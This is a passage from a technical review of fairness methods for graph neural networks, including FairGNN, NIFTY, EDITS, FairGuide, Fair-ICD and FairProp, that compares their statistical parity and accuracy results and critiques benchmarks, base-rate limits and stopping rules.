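The adversary adjusts its weights to maximize the following quantity, while the other two parts minimize it:

L_label + L_group + α |Cov(Â, S)| + β ( E[log D(h) ∣ Â = 1] + E[log(1 − D(h)) ∣ Â = 0] )

L_label and L_group are the ordinary prediction losses of the classifier and the estimator, and α and β set the weight of the two fairness terms. (Dai and Wang print the β term with a minus sign, which is right only if it stands for the adversary's loss, the opposite of how they define it.)

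The β term is large when the adversary predicts the group well. For a given classifier, the best adversary is

D(h) = p(h ∣ Â = 1) / ( p(h ∣ Â = 1) + p(h ∣ Â = 0) )

Substituting this into the β term gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The classifier therefore minimizes this term by giving h the same distribution in both estimated groups. Any score computed from h then also has the same distribution in both groups, which is the strong form of parity.

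The covariance term covers only the weak form of statistical parity. If q is the share of people in the first group, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the gap between the groups' average scores. In the lending example, with averages of 0.6 and 0.3, it is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Dai and Wang include the term because adversarial training is unstable and sometimes fails to converge.

A method can enforce statistical parity using estimated groups in place of real ones. Suppose 80% of the people the estimator puts in Group A belong there, and 30% of those it puts in Group B actually belong to Group A. The gap in positive prediction rates between the estimated groups is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 times the true gap, so if one is zero, so is the other. But any gap that remains between the estimated groups means a true gap twice as large.

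This argument assumes that, within each true group, the estimator's mistakes are independent of h. Dai and Wang defend the assumption by pointing out that the two networks share no parameters. But both networks use the same features and links, so someone in Group A whose friends are all in Group B is likely to get both a wrong group estimate and a representation typical of Group B.

FairGNN was tested on the two Pokec samples, with region as the protected attribute, and on the network of basketball players. The protected attribute was known for only 200 users in each Pokec sample and for 50 players. The results compare an ordinary GCN with the same GCN inside FairGNN.

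| Network | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.2% → 70.0% | 0.099 → 0.009 | 0.091 → 0.017 |
| Pokec-n | 70.5% → 70.1% | 0.096 → 0.008 | 0.128 → 0.011 |
| Basketball players | 71.2% → 71.1% | 0.079 → 0.010 | 0.178 → 0.012 |

Without the estimator, FairGNN's ΔSP on Pokec-z stayed much higher. An estimator that ignored the links predicted region less well (AUROC 0.69 against 0.80), but using it made FairGNN's ΔSP only slightly worse. The links help because most friends live in the same region. This homophily strengthens the group signal, but it also makes missing regions easier to predict.

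### Flipping the protected attribute

NIFTY starts from counterfactual fairness instead of parity. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, train a GNN to give each person nearly the same representation after small changes to the data. They flip the person's protected attribute, add random noise to some of the other features and delete a few links. The objective is

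(1 − λ) L_label + λ × ½ [ d(t(z), z′) + d(t(z′), z) ]

where z and z′ are the person's representations before and after the changes, d is a distance based on the angle between two vectors, and t is an extra layer that maps one representation onto the other. In each distance, training treats the second item as fixed and moves only the first. The experiments use λ = 0.6. NIFTY also rescales the weights that each layer applies to a person's own features, so that a flipped attribute cannot have a growing effect as it passes through the layers.

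Passing the flip test is much easier than satisfying parity. A GNN that never received the protected attribute would pass because there would be nothing to flip. It could still infer a person's group from their friends' attributes, which the test leaves unchanged.

Agarwal and colleagues built networks of 1,000 German bank clients, 18,876 American defendants and 30,000 credit-card customers by linking people with similar records, then added NIFTY to five GNN designs. The statistical parity gap, ΔSP, fell in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For a GCN on the German data, with gender as the protected attribute, it fell from 0.419 to 0.151. With one design on the credit-card data, flipping the age group changed the predicted label of 6% of customers without NIFTY and 0.02% with it, but ΔSP fell only from 0.127 to 0.118.

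On the defendant data, NIFTY lowered the GCN's ΔSP from 0.085 to 0.032, but AUROC also fell from 0.87 to 0.81, which contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' claim that NIFTY does not sacrifice predictive performance.

### Editing the network

EDITS, which Dong and colleagues published in 2022, changes a graph's features and links to bring the two groups' distributions closer together. A developer can then train any GNN on the result. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) point out in *FairProp* that the same links carry information about both the label and the group, so removing one kind of information disturbs the other, and EDITS gives no direct control over the trade-off. Choosing which links to change also takes a lot of memory, and Wo and colleagues ran out when they tried EDITS on Pokec-n.

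Editing has a practical problem too if the goal is to change a real community and not just a data file. People don't want a platform to delete their friendships. FairGuide, the 2025 method of Lu and colleagues, therefore only adds links, such as a platform might suggest to its users, and works within a fixed budget. It doesn't need to know what a later model will predict, because it uses communities as a stand-in for the label:

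1. Group people into communities by their features alone.
2. Blend each person's community membership with that of their neighbours, several times over.
3. Calculate ΔSP for the communities, using the version for several labels.
4. For every missing link, calculate how much adding it would reduce that gap, and give extra weight to links between groups.
5. Add the 100 links with the highest scores, after a little random noise, and start again from the second step.

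Lu and colleagues prove that if communities are unrelated to the group and closely correlated with a later model's predictions, those predictions cannot correlate strongly with the group. But the guarantee is loose, because if communities and predictions correlate at 0.9, predictions and group can still correlate at up to √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44. With groups of equal size and half of all people selected, ΔSP can then reach 0.44.

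In practice the method did far better than this. Lu and colleagues tested it on Pokec and on a network of 32,132 GitHub developers, who were grouped by whether their country is developed or developing and labeled by whether they have more than 35 followers. Every method added the same number of links, between 1.5% and 4% of the existing total, and a GCN then made the predictions. F1 is an accuracy measure that combines PPV and TPR.

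| Network | Measure | Original links | Random links added | EDITS, adding links only | FairGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | ΔSP | 0.125 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| | F1 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.778 |
| Pokec-n | ΔSP | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| | F1 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| Pokec-z | ΔSP | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| | F1 | 0.706 | 0.705 | 0.671 | 0.702 |

The placement of the links seems to matter more than their number. On Pokec-n, the budget was about 22,000 links. Even if all of them had joined people in different regions, the share of cross-region links would have risen only from 4.3% to 7.1%, yet ΔSP fell by 85%.

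The experiment also assumes that people accept every suggestion. On GitHub, the links record who follows whom and the label is a count of followers, so real new links would change some of the labels the model is supposed to predict.

### Balancing each person's neighbours

Adversarial training and link deletion remove information about the group, but they also remove some information about the label. FairSIN, a 2024 method, instead supplements each person's features with those of neighbours from other groups, to offset the one-sided mix the person would otherwise receive. This requires neighbours from other groups, which most users in Pokec-n don't have.

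Wo and colleagues address this shortage with a related method, Fair-ICD. For each user, it finds the most similar user in the other region. It then replaces each link between users in the same region with a link to the neighbour's match, and keeps cross-region links as they are. The average Pokec-n user then has 8.13 neighbours in the other region, about half of all their neighbours, and only 8,183 users have none.

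A small network then learns to use a user's features to predict the average features of this mixed neighbourhood. Fair-ICD adds the prediction to the user's features and runs an ordinary GNN on the original links. It uses an adversary as a further safeguard.

Fair-ICD may reduce the difference between the two regions' neighbourhoods by less than the formula (2h − 1) from the calculation on averaging suggests. About half of the neighbours now come from each region, so the formula gives a difference close to zero, but it assumes that neighbours are typical of their group. Fair-ICD instead picks the ones who most resemble the people they replace. If every match were perfect, the average would not change at all, so how much the method can offset depends on how imperfect the matches are.

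On Pokec-n, Fair-ICD raised a GCN's accuracy from 68.6% to 69.1% and lowered ΔSP from 0.038 to 0.007. Wo and colleagues present this as evidence that offsetting bias works better than dropping links or masking features. However, their "edge-dropping" figures are identical to those for NIFTY, which also flips attributes and rescales weights, and their "bias-offsetting" figures are those for the full Fair-ICD, including its adversary. Because they compare whole methods, their results cannot isolate the effect of the new neighbours.

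### Parity inside the propagation layers

The methods so far leave the GNN's averaging step unchanged and compensate for it elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues' FMP was an early exception. It penalizes the gap in predicted probabilities between groups during message passing, but the penalty makes the optimization problem non-convex, so the layers may not reach the best solution.

FairProp, from October 2026, imposes a simpler condition. Kariotakis and Konar start from APPNP, a GNN design that first turns each person's features into a representation H₀ without using the links, and then repeats

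H ← (1 − γ) N H + γ H₀

where N averages over neighbours and γ, usually 0.1, controls how strongly each person is pulled back to their starting point. These steps gradually solve an optimization problem that balances closeness to H₀ against similarity between linked people. FairProp adds the constraint that both groups must have the same average representation. To meet it, each layer makes one more calculation for every person in group a:

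h ← h + m − m_a

where m is the average over everyone and m_a is the average over the person's group. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 among 900 people in Group A and 0.3 among 100 people in Group B. The overall average is 0.57, so everyone in Group A moves down by 0.03 and everyone in Group B moves up by 0.27.

The smaller group moves nine times as far, which Kariotakis and Konar consider unfair in itself. This is their main argument against correcting only once, after the last layer. When the correction happens in every layer, averaging over neighbours spreads it through the network, so people with many links to the other group move less than people linked mostly to their own.

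The final correction is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold, and it carries the same legal risk. The model's last step computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of h, so shifting h by the same amount for everyone in a group adds a constant to that group's scores.

Equal averages also do not guarantee equal selection rates. Kariotakis and Konar prove a bound on the gap in average predicted probability. One part of the bound depends on the difference between the groups' average representations, and another depends on the spread within each group. FairProp makes the first part zero. Kariotakis and Konar also tried penalizing the spread in link prediction, a related task, but the gap reached zero only when the model could no longer predict well, because a strong penalty pushes all the representations towards the same point.

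The node classification experiments used only the correction. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP, averaged over 20 runs. The protected attribute is age for the credit-card customers, race for the defendants, and gender for Pokec, where the FairGNN experiments used a different attribute. FairGAT is a GNN that gives less weight to links that contribute to the disparity.

| Method | Credit-card customers | Defendants | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
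|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 80.9%, 0.035 | 67.1%, 0.184 | 67.6%, 0.052 | 67.7%, 0.066 |
| FairProp | 80.8%, 0.004 | 66.8%, 0.035 | 67.2%, 0.007 | 67.3%, 0.002 |
| FairGAT | 79.4%, 0.012 | 67.8%, 0.151 | 69.4%, 0.020 | 68.6%, 0.023 |
| FMP | 81.2%, 0.035 | 69.8%, 0.191 | 65.8%, 0.039 | 65.3%, 0.017 |

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with 14 fairness methods, some of which could not run on the larger networks. None had a smaller ΔSP than FairProp on any of the four networks, though one tied with it on the credit-card data. FairProp's accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points below APPNP's. Some of the other methods were more accurate but had a larger ΔSP. A version of FairProp that allows a small difference between the group averages gave almost the same results until the allowed difference reached about 0.01. Beyond that, ΔSP rose and accuracy hardly changed.

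Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, change the propagation more gradually. They treat it as heat spreading through the network. Differences between linked people fade quickly, while differences between parts of the network with few links between them fade slowly. If the two groups are such parts, the gap between them outlasts most other differences. Their simplest remedy changes the matrix L that drives the process:

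L′ = L + γ z zᵀ

Here γ sets the strength of the correction. The vector z has a positive entry for each member of one group and a negative entry for each member of the other, scaled so that multiplying it by everyone's values gives a multiple of the gap between the group averages. The extra term gradually shrinks that gap, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues prove that the gap eventually disappears. FairProp instead removes the gap in every layer. Another version speeds up the decay of only those slowly decaying patterns that correlate with the group.

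The next table shows results for that other version and several alternatives, averaged over a set of standard fairness datasets. "Unmodified diffusion" is the same model without the correction.

| Method | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified diffusion | 58.5% | 0.114 |
| Diffusion with slow group patterns damped | 70.2% | 0.060 |
| GCN | 66.4% | 0.086 |
| FairGNN | 68.0% | 0.052 |
| FairSIN | 66.5% | 0.085 |
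| Undersampling the training data | 66.8% | 0.037 |
| Reweighting the records, without the links | 70.3% | 0.052 |

The corrected model is better than the unmodified one on both measures. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say their methods take the top three places for ΔSP, but undersampling has a lower ΔSP than any of them in their own results. Reweighting, a much older method that ignores the network, matches their best model's accuracy with a slightly smaller gap. The standard deviations of ΔSP, which run from 0.04 to 0.15, are too large for these averages to rank the better methods.

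### What the developer has to know about each person

A method that equalizes groups needs to know who belongs to them, and the requirement varies more than the results do.

| Method | Whose group the developer needs | Does a prediction depend directly on the person's recorded group? |
|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | A small sample, such as 200 of 67,797 users | No |
| NIFTY | Everyone | Yes, as an input, though training weakens its effect |
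| EDITS, FairGuide | Everyone in the network | No, only through the edited data |
| Fair-ICD | Everyone in the network used for training | No |
| FairProp, damped diffusion | Everyone, including the people it classifies | Yes, in every layer |

If a social network's users have not stated their ethnicity, FairGNN is the only one of these methods that a developer could use as published. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could replace each person's group with a probability from a classifier, much as Dai and Wang did.

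Almost all of this work also assumes two groups and two labels. NIFTY's flip makes sense only if the attribute has two values, and Dai and Wang leave more than two groups to future research. FairProp's correction works for any number of groups, but Kariotakis and Konar tested it on node classification with only two groups. Researchers often get two groups by merging smaller ones. The basketball data put all players from outside the United States in one group, and the GitHub data divide countries into developed and developing. A model could reach a ΔSP of zero on GitHub while selecting Indian developers at half the rate of Brazilian ones.

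## What do the graph experiments show?

Most of the graph methods cut ΔSP sharply and lost little accuracy. These results seem too good, given the proofs that statistical parity conflicts with other criteria. Part of the explanation is that most of the usual test networks have small differences in base rates, so the conflict is weak there. The rest is that some methods get a small ΔSP by predicting the same label for nearly everyone.

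### Links do not change the arithmetic

The proofs use only counts of people and don't assume that the model judges each person separately. If the bank's applicants were linked and a GNN made the decisions with the same error rates as before, the gap in selection rates would still be 0.18. Links can help a model tell repayers from defaulters, but the impossibility results still hold.

Those limits depend on the base rates of the test nodes, which an auditor with reliable labels can calculate before training a model. The gap between the groups' base rates is also the ΔSP of a perfect classifier. Bargh and colleagues call ignoring this gap a sort of base-rate fallacy.

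*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) reports how many people in each group have each label in nine networks. Three of them are new and come from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Each node is a person, and each link is a relationship such as parent and child. In YAGO and DBpedia, the model predicts whether someone works in politics, government, education or academia rather than in arts or entertainment, and the groups are people of Western and non-Western nationality. In Wikidata, it predicts whether someone is a politician, and the groups are men and women.

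The base rates below follow from Sasaki's counts. The last two columns describe a GCN without any fairness method.

| Network | Base rates of the two groups | Base-rate gap | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner label | Accuracy of GCN | ΔSP of GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 0.21, 0.77 | 0.557 | 66.8% | 67.1% | 0.020 |
| DBpedia | 0.55, 0.67 | 0.125 | 61.1% | 54.9% | 0.100 |
| Defendants | 0.41, 0.34 | 0.075 | 62.4% | 91.3% | 0.083 |
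| Pokec-z, large sample | 0.27, 0.33 | 0.066 | 70.8% | 90.1% | 0.063 |
| Credit-card customers | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.056 | 77.9% | 78.2% | 0.038 |
| Pokec-n, small sample | 0.43, 0.47 | 0.033 | 55.5% | 66.5% | 0.079 |
| Pokec-z, small sample | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.032 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 0.071 |
| YAGO | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.020 | 51.9% | 69.9% | 0.244 |
| Pokec-n, large sample | 0.29, 0.27 | 0.015 | 71.6% | 89.1% | 0.026 |

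### Where the conflict is severe

If a developer allows gaps of 0.05 in both selection rates and error rates, the bound by Matsui Smola and Smola limits TPR − FPR to 0.18 on Wikidata and 0.80 on DBpedia, and sets no limit on the other seven networks.

On Wikidata, overall accuracy would hide most of the damage to predictions for women, because women are only 18% of the people with known labels. A classifier could label every man correctly and reach parity by labeling 77% of women as politicians, including all the actual politicians. It would be correct for 90% of people overall but wrong for 56% of women. ΔSP and ΔEO would both be zero, since parity and equal opportunity can hold together if false positive rates differ, and here those rates would be 0 for men and 0.71 for women.

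Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, built a network with an even larger base-rate gap. It links 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players who follow one another on Twitter, and the model predicts each player's sport. Baseball players make up 92% of the white players and 7% of the Black players, a gap of 0.86. A GCN got 95% of the players right with a ΔSP of 0.81. No classifier that accurate could have a small ΔSP, because ΔSP can differ from the base-rate gap by at most the sum of the two groups' error rates. FairGNN lowered ΔSP only to 0.78. Exact parity would mean getting at least 43% of the players wrong. There seems to be little reason to want that here, since correctly predicting that someone plays baseball harms nobody.

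The networks researchers use most are much easier. In the experiments by Kariotakis and Konar, the unmodified model had a ΔSP of 0.184 on the defendants, more than twice the base-rate gap of 0.075 in Sasaki's counts. A fairness method could therefore remove most of that disparity without running into the conflict, as FairProp did.

### Trade-offs that the base rates do not explain

Sasaki combined eight training methods (ordinary training and seven fairness methods) with four GNN designs and three rules for when to stop training. Sasaki tried all 96 combinations on all nine networks, although some ran out of memory or time. The first rule keeps the version of the model with the best accuracy on held-out validation nodes, and the second keeps the one with the best F1 on those nodes. The third keeps the version with the highest score, calculated as accuracy plus F1 minus half the sum of ΔSP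 and ΔEO.

On the knowledge graphs, the more accurate combinations generally had larger gaps in statistical parity (ΔSP). The correlation between accuracy and ΔSP was 0.88 on YAGO, 0.84 on DBpedia and 0.67 on Wikidata, but ranged from −0.33 to 0.38 on the other six networks. Sasaki concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is clearer on knowledge graphs, and that existing methods may not suit them.

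The impossibility results cannot explain the disparity on YAGO, which has the strongest correlation and a base-rate gap of only 0.02. With equal error rates, no classifier could have a ΔSP above 0.02 on this dataset. The GCN's ΔSP was 0.244 and its ΔEO was 0.33, so almost all of its disparity came from treating people with the same label differently. An accurate model could mathematically avoid that difference in treatment, but none of the models Sasaki tested did.

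Some of the correlation probably comes from models that learned very little. Such a model gives nearly everyone the same label, so its accuracy is low and its gaps are small. On Wikidata, for example, the ordinary GCN had an accuracy of 67.1%, barely above the 66.8% it would get by calling everyone a politician, and a ΔSP of 0.02. FairSIN, which adds features from neighbours in other groups, reached 73.0% with a ΔSP of 0.21. Undersampling, which discards some of the training examples, reached 72.2% with a ΔSP of 0.20. Judged by ΔSP alone, both fairness methods look far worse than the ordinary GCN, even though they learned more about who is a politician.

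The results on DBpedia are even worse. Sasaki gives full results for two settings, a GCN stopped at its best accuracy and another design, H2GCN, stopped by the third rule. No method in either setting reached the 61.1% accuracy of always predicting the more common label. The trade-off on DBpedia may therefore be mostly a comparison among models that do worse than this baseline.

Sasaki also estimated how much of the variation in ΔSP each choice accounts for. On the knowledge graphs, the training method accounted for 49%, the stopping rule for 47% and the GNN design for 4%. When to stop training, which many papers mention only in passing, therefore mattered about as much there as the choice of fairness method. On the Pokec samples, the method accounted for 84% and the stopping rule for 15%.

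### Small gaps from predicting one label

The network of credit-card customers shows the problem of near-constant predictions most clearly. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, FairSIN's false positive rate on this network reached 99.8%, and other methods with small gaps had rates nearly as high. The table's TPR − FPR values are calculated from each method's accuracy, its false positive rate and the share of customers with the positive label. FairGP and DAB-GNN are fairness methods from 2025.

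| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | TPR − FPR | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for everyone | 77.9% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 99.8% | 0.00 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 84.7% | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 78.4% | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| EDITS | 73.4% | 42.7% | 0.35 | 0.115 | 0.097 |
| GCN, no fairness method | 75.7% | 46.0% | 0.36 | 0.146 | 0.123 |
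| FairGSE | 75.1% | 41.5% | 0.38 | 0.051 | 0.034 |

This shortcut can help even if a model doesn't label everyone positive. As the model labels more people positive, both groups' selection rates and true positive rates get closer to 1, which limits how large the gaps between the groups can be.

The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, because always predicting the positive label is more accurate than the GCN, even though the GCN can tell the two kinds of customer apart to some degree. A paper that reports only accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO would rank FairSIN above the GCN on all three.

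The age groups' base rates differ by 0.056, so a model with the GCN's signal of 0.36 and equal error rates across the groups would have a ΔSP of only 0.02. The methods with the smallest fairness gaps lost most of their ability to predict, but in principle the base rates did not require this.

Ye and colleagues' own method, FairGSE, gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 that is adjusted during training. It favours weights that raise the network's structural entropy, a measure of how evenly connections are spread, so that information flows more evenly across groups. A second term in the objective keeps the reweighted network close to the original. On the credit-card customers, FairGSE had the strongest signal in the table and about a third of the GCN's ΔSP, which is better than a ΔSP near zero with no signal.

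Two claims in the FairGSE paper do not hold. Its theorem caps the false positive rate of any classifier, and at maximum entropy the cap is below 50%. But a classifier that predicts the positive label for everyone has a rate of 100% on every network. The paper also reports that FairGSE cut false positives on Pokec-n by 39% relative to the second-best method. That figure matches a comparison with FairVGNN, another fairness method, whose rate was 30.4%. The second-best method was FairGP, with a rate of 19.0% compared with FairGSE's 18.5%.

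### Which customers are "positive"?

Judging by the label counts, FairSIN classifies nearly all customers as people who pay, though Ye and colleagues write that it classifies them as defaulters. In the original records, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), the label 1 means default, and there are 3.52 other customers for every defaulter, so about 22% default. In the network version, 78% have the label 1. The labels must have been switched between the two versions, so that 1 now means a customer who pays.

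Agarwal and colleagues, who built the network for their NIFTY experiments, describe the task as predicting default. But they took the records from a processed version of the data, and the switch may have happened there.

FairSIN predicted that nearly everyone would pay, including 99.8% of the customers who went on to default. A lender who relied on it would extend credit to almost all applicants and lose money, whereas Ye and colleagues' description implies that the lender would refuse almost all of them. Their description also implies that ΔEO measures the gap among customers who default, when it actually measures the gap among those who pay.

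### A model that ignores the links

In 2024, Qian and colleagues examined whether the standard graph datasets were suitable for testing graph methods. Three of these datasets, covering German bank clients, defendants and credit-card customers, began as ordinary tables. They compared GNNs with an MLP, which ignores the links. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

| Model | German bank clients | Defendants | Credit-card customers |
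|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 71.4%, 0.073 | 88.1%, 0.008 | 76.9%, 0.023 |
| GCN | 71.5%, 0.367 | 84.5%, 0.074 | 73.6%, 0.115 |
| FairGNN | 69.8%, 0.018 | 84.5%, 0.073 | 73.4%, 0.044 |
| NIFTY | 70.4%, 0.048 | 77.7%, 0.050 | 73.5%, 0.086 |

The MLP was at least as accurate as the GCN, to within 0.2 points, on all three, and its gap was much smaller. Qian and colleagues explain that links made from similar features repeat what the features already contain and add noise. On the German network, 41% of the links join people with different labels, so averaging over neighbours often mixes good and bad credit risks.

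This was a fair warning, but the MLP's success comes partly from the same shortcut. On the credit-card customers, its averages and spreads over five runs almost exactly match a pattern in which four runs had a ΔSP of zero and an accuracy of 77.9%, and one had a ΔSP of 0.113 and an accuracy of 73.0%. The MLP therefore almost certainly predicted that everyone would pay in four of the five runs.

The German results are similar but less extreme. About 70% of the clients are good risks, so always predicting a good risk is about 70% accurate. Judging from the averages, the MLP predicted a good risk for roughly 95% of the good risks and 84% of the bad ones, compared with 81% and 52% for the GCN. The GCN therefore distinguished good risks from bad ones better than the MLP did, but its ΔSP of 0.367 is still worrying, since the base-rate gap between men and women is only 0.075.

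The MLP was clearly better without such a shortcut only on the defendants, and even there the comparison depends on which GCN is used. Qian and colleagues limited theirs to 16 units per layer, while Sasaki tried up to 256 and reached 91.3%. Despite its near-parity, the MLP also had unequal error rates (ΔEO was 0.044), as it must when the base rates differ by 0.075 and the predictions are good.

### When to stop training

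Training usually passes over the data many times, and the developer must decide which intermediate version of the model to keep. Qian and colleagues found three rules in use:

- Discard versions whose accuracy or AUROC is below a preset threshold, then keep the one with the smallest fairness gaps.
- Keep the version with the lowest prediction loss on the validation data.
- Keep the version with the highest AUROC on the validation data.

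For NIFTY on the German clients, these rules gave ΔSP values of 0.026, 0.082 and 0.056, although the first two rules gave the same accuracy, 69.2%. In the paper's appendix, the same comparison gives 0.017, 0.011 and 0.069. This reverses the order of the first two rules, so their order also depends on the set of runs. The NIFTY experiments had used the lowest-loss rule for NIFTY and the highest-AUROC rule for FairGNN, so the choice of rule may have affected which method looked better.

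Selecting the model version with the highest AUROC can fail completely. When Qian and colleagues tested FairGNN on the basketball network, this rule selected a version that predicted the negative label for everyone. Its F1 and both fairness gaps were therefore zero, and its accuracy was 47.9%.

Qian and colleagues propose a common rule for all methods, which considers only versions within 5% to 10% of the best validation accuracy, AUROC and F1, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. This is an improvement, but it accepted the constant MLP on the credit-card customers. When 78% of the labels are positive, predicting everyone positive gives high accuracy and F1. AUROC does not reveal the problem either, because it measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the threshold. Adding the false positive rate to the rule would help.

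### One network name, several different results

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, compared ten methods, seven for group fairness and three for individual fairness, on seven networks. The smallest gaps came mostly from FairWalk and CrossWalk, which do not use people's features. They learn each person's position from random walks along the links and steer the walks to visit both groups. On Pokec-n, ΔSP was 0.003 for FairWalk and 0.002 for CrossWalk, compared with 0.147 for a GCN.

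These two methods are also weak predictors. CrossWalk had an AUROC of 0.514 on the German clients, barely better than guessing. They also did worse on another fairness criterion, the difference in AUROC between the groups, which was 0.168 for CrossWalk on the German clients and 0.029 for the GCN. Dong and colleagues conclude that a single method can hardly do well on every fairness measure. Four of the five GNN-based methods for group fairness also ran out of memory on a network of 129,726 researchers linked by joint papers.

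Four sets of experiments use networks with the same names, so we can check whether their results agree in the simplest case, the ΔSP of a GCN with no fairness method.

| Network | Sasaki | Ye and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.083 | Not tested | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Credit-card customers | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Pokec-n, large sample | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.078 | 0.147 |
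| Pokec-z, large sample | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.104 |

The graph experiments give similar results only for the network of defendants. The GCN predicts well there, with an accuracy of 84% to 91%, and its ΔSP is close to the base-rate gap of 0.075. On the other networks, the estimates of ΔSP differ by a factor of four or more. The researchers tuned and stopped training their models differently, and they did not always use the same network. For example, the network of credit-card customers has 200,526 links in Dong and colleagues' version and 1,421,858 in Qian and colleagues'.

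Rankings of fairness methods are not stable either. On the German clients, Qian and colleagues measured a smaller ΔSP for FairGNN (0.018) than for NIFTY (0.048), while Dong and colleagues measured a larger one (0.142 for FairGNN and 0.003 for NIFTY). A claim that a new method halves the ΔSP of an older one therefore means little unless the same researchers ran both with the same links and the same stopping rule.

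The design of the underlying GNN can matter more than a fairness method. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested three designs on a crowdsourcing network, predicting which workers the platform banned and comparing workers by education. A GCN had a ΔSP of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.748. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had a ΔSP of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.700. SAGE predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.756 and a ΔSP of 0.066, but it had the largest AUROC gap between the two groups of workers, 0.137.
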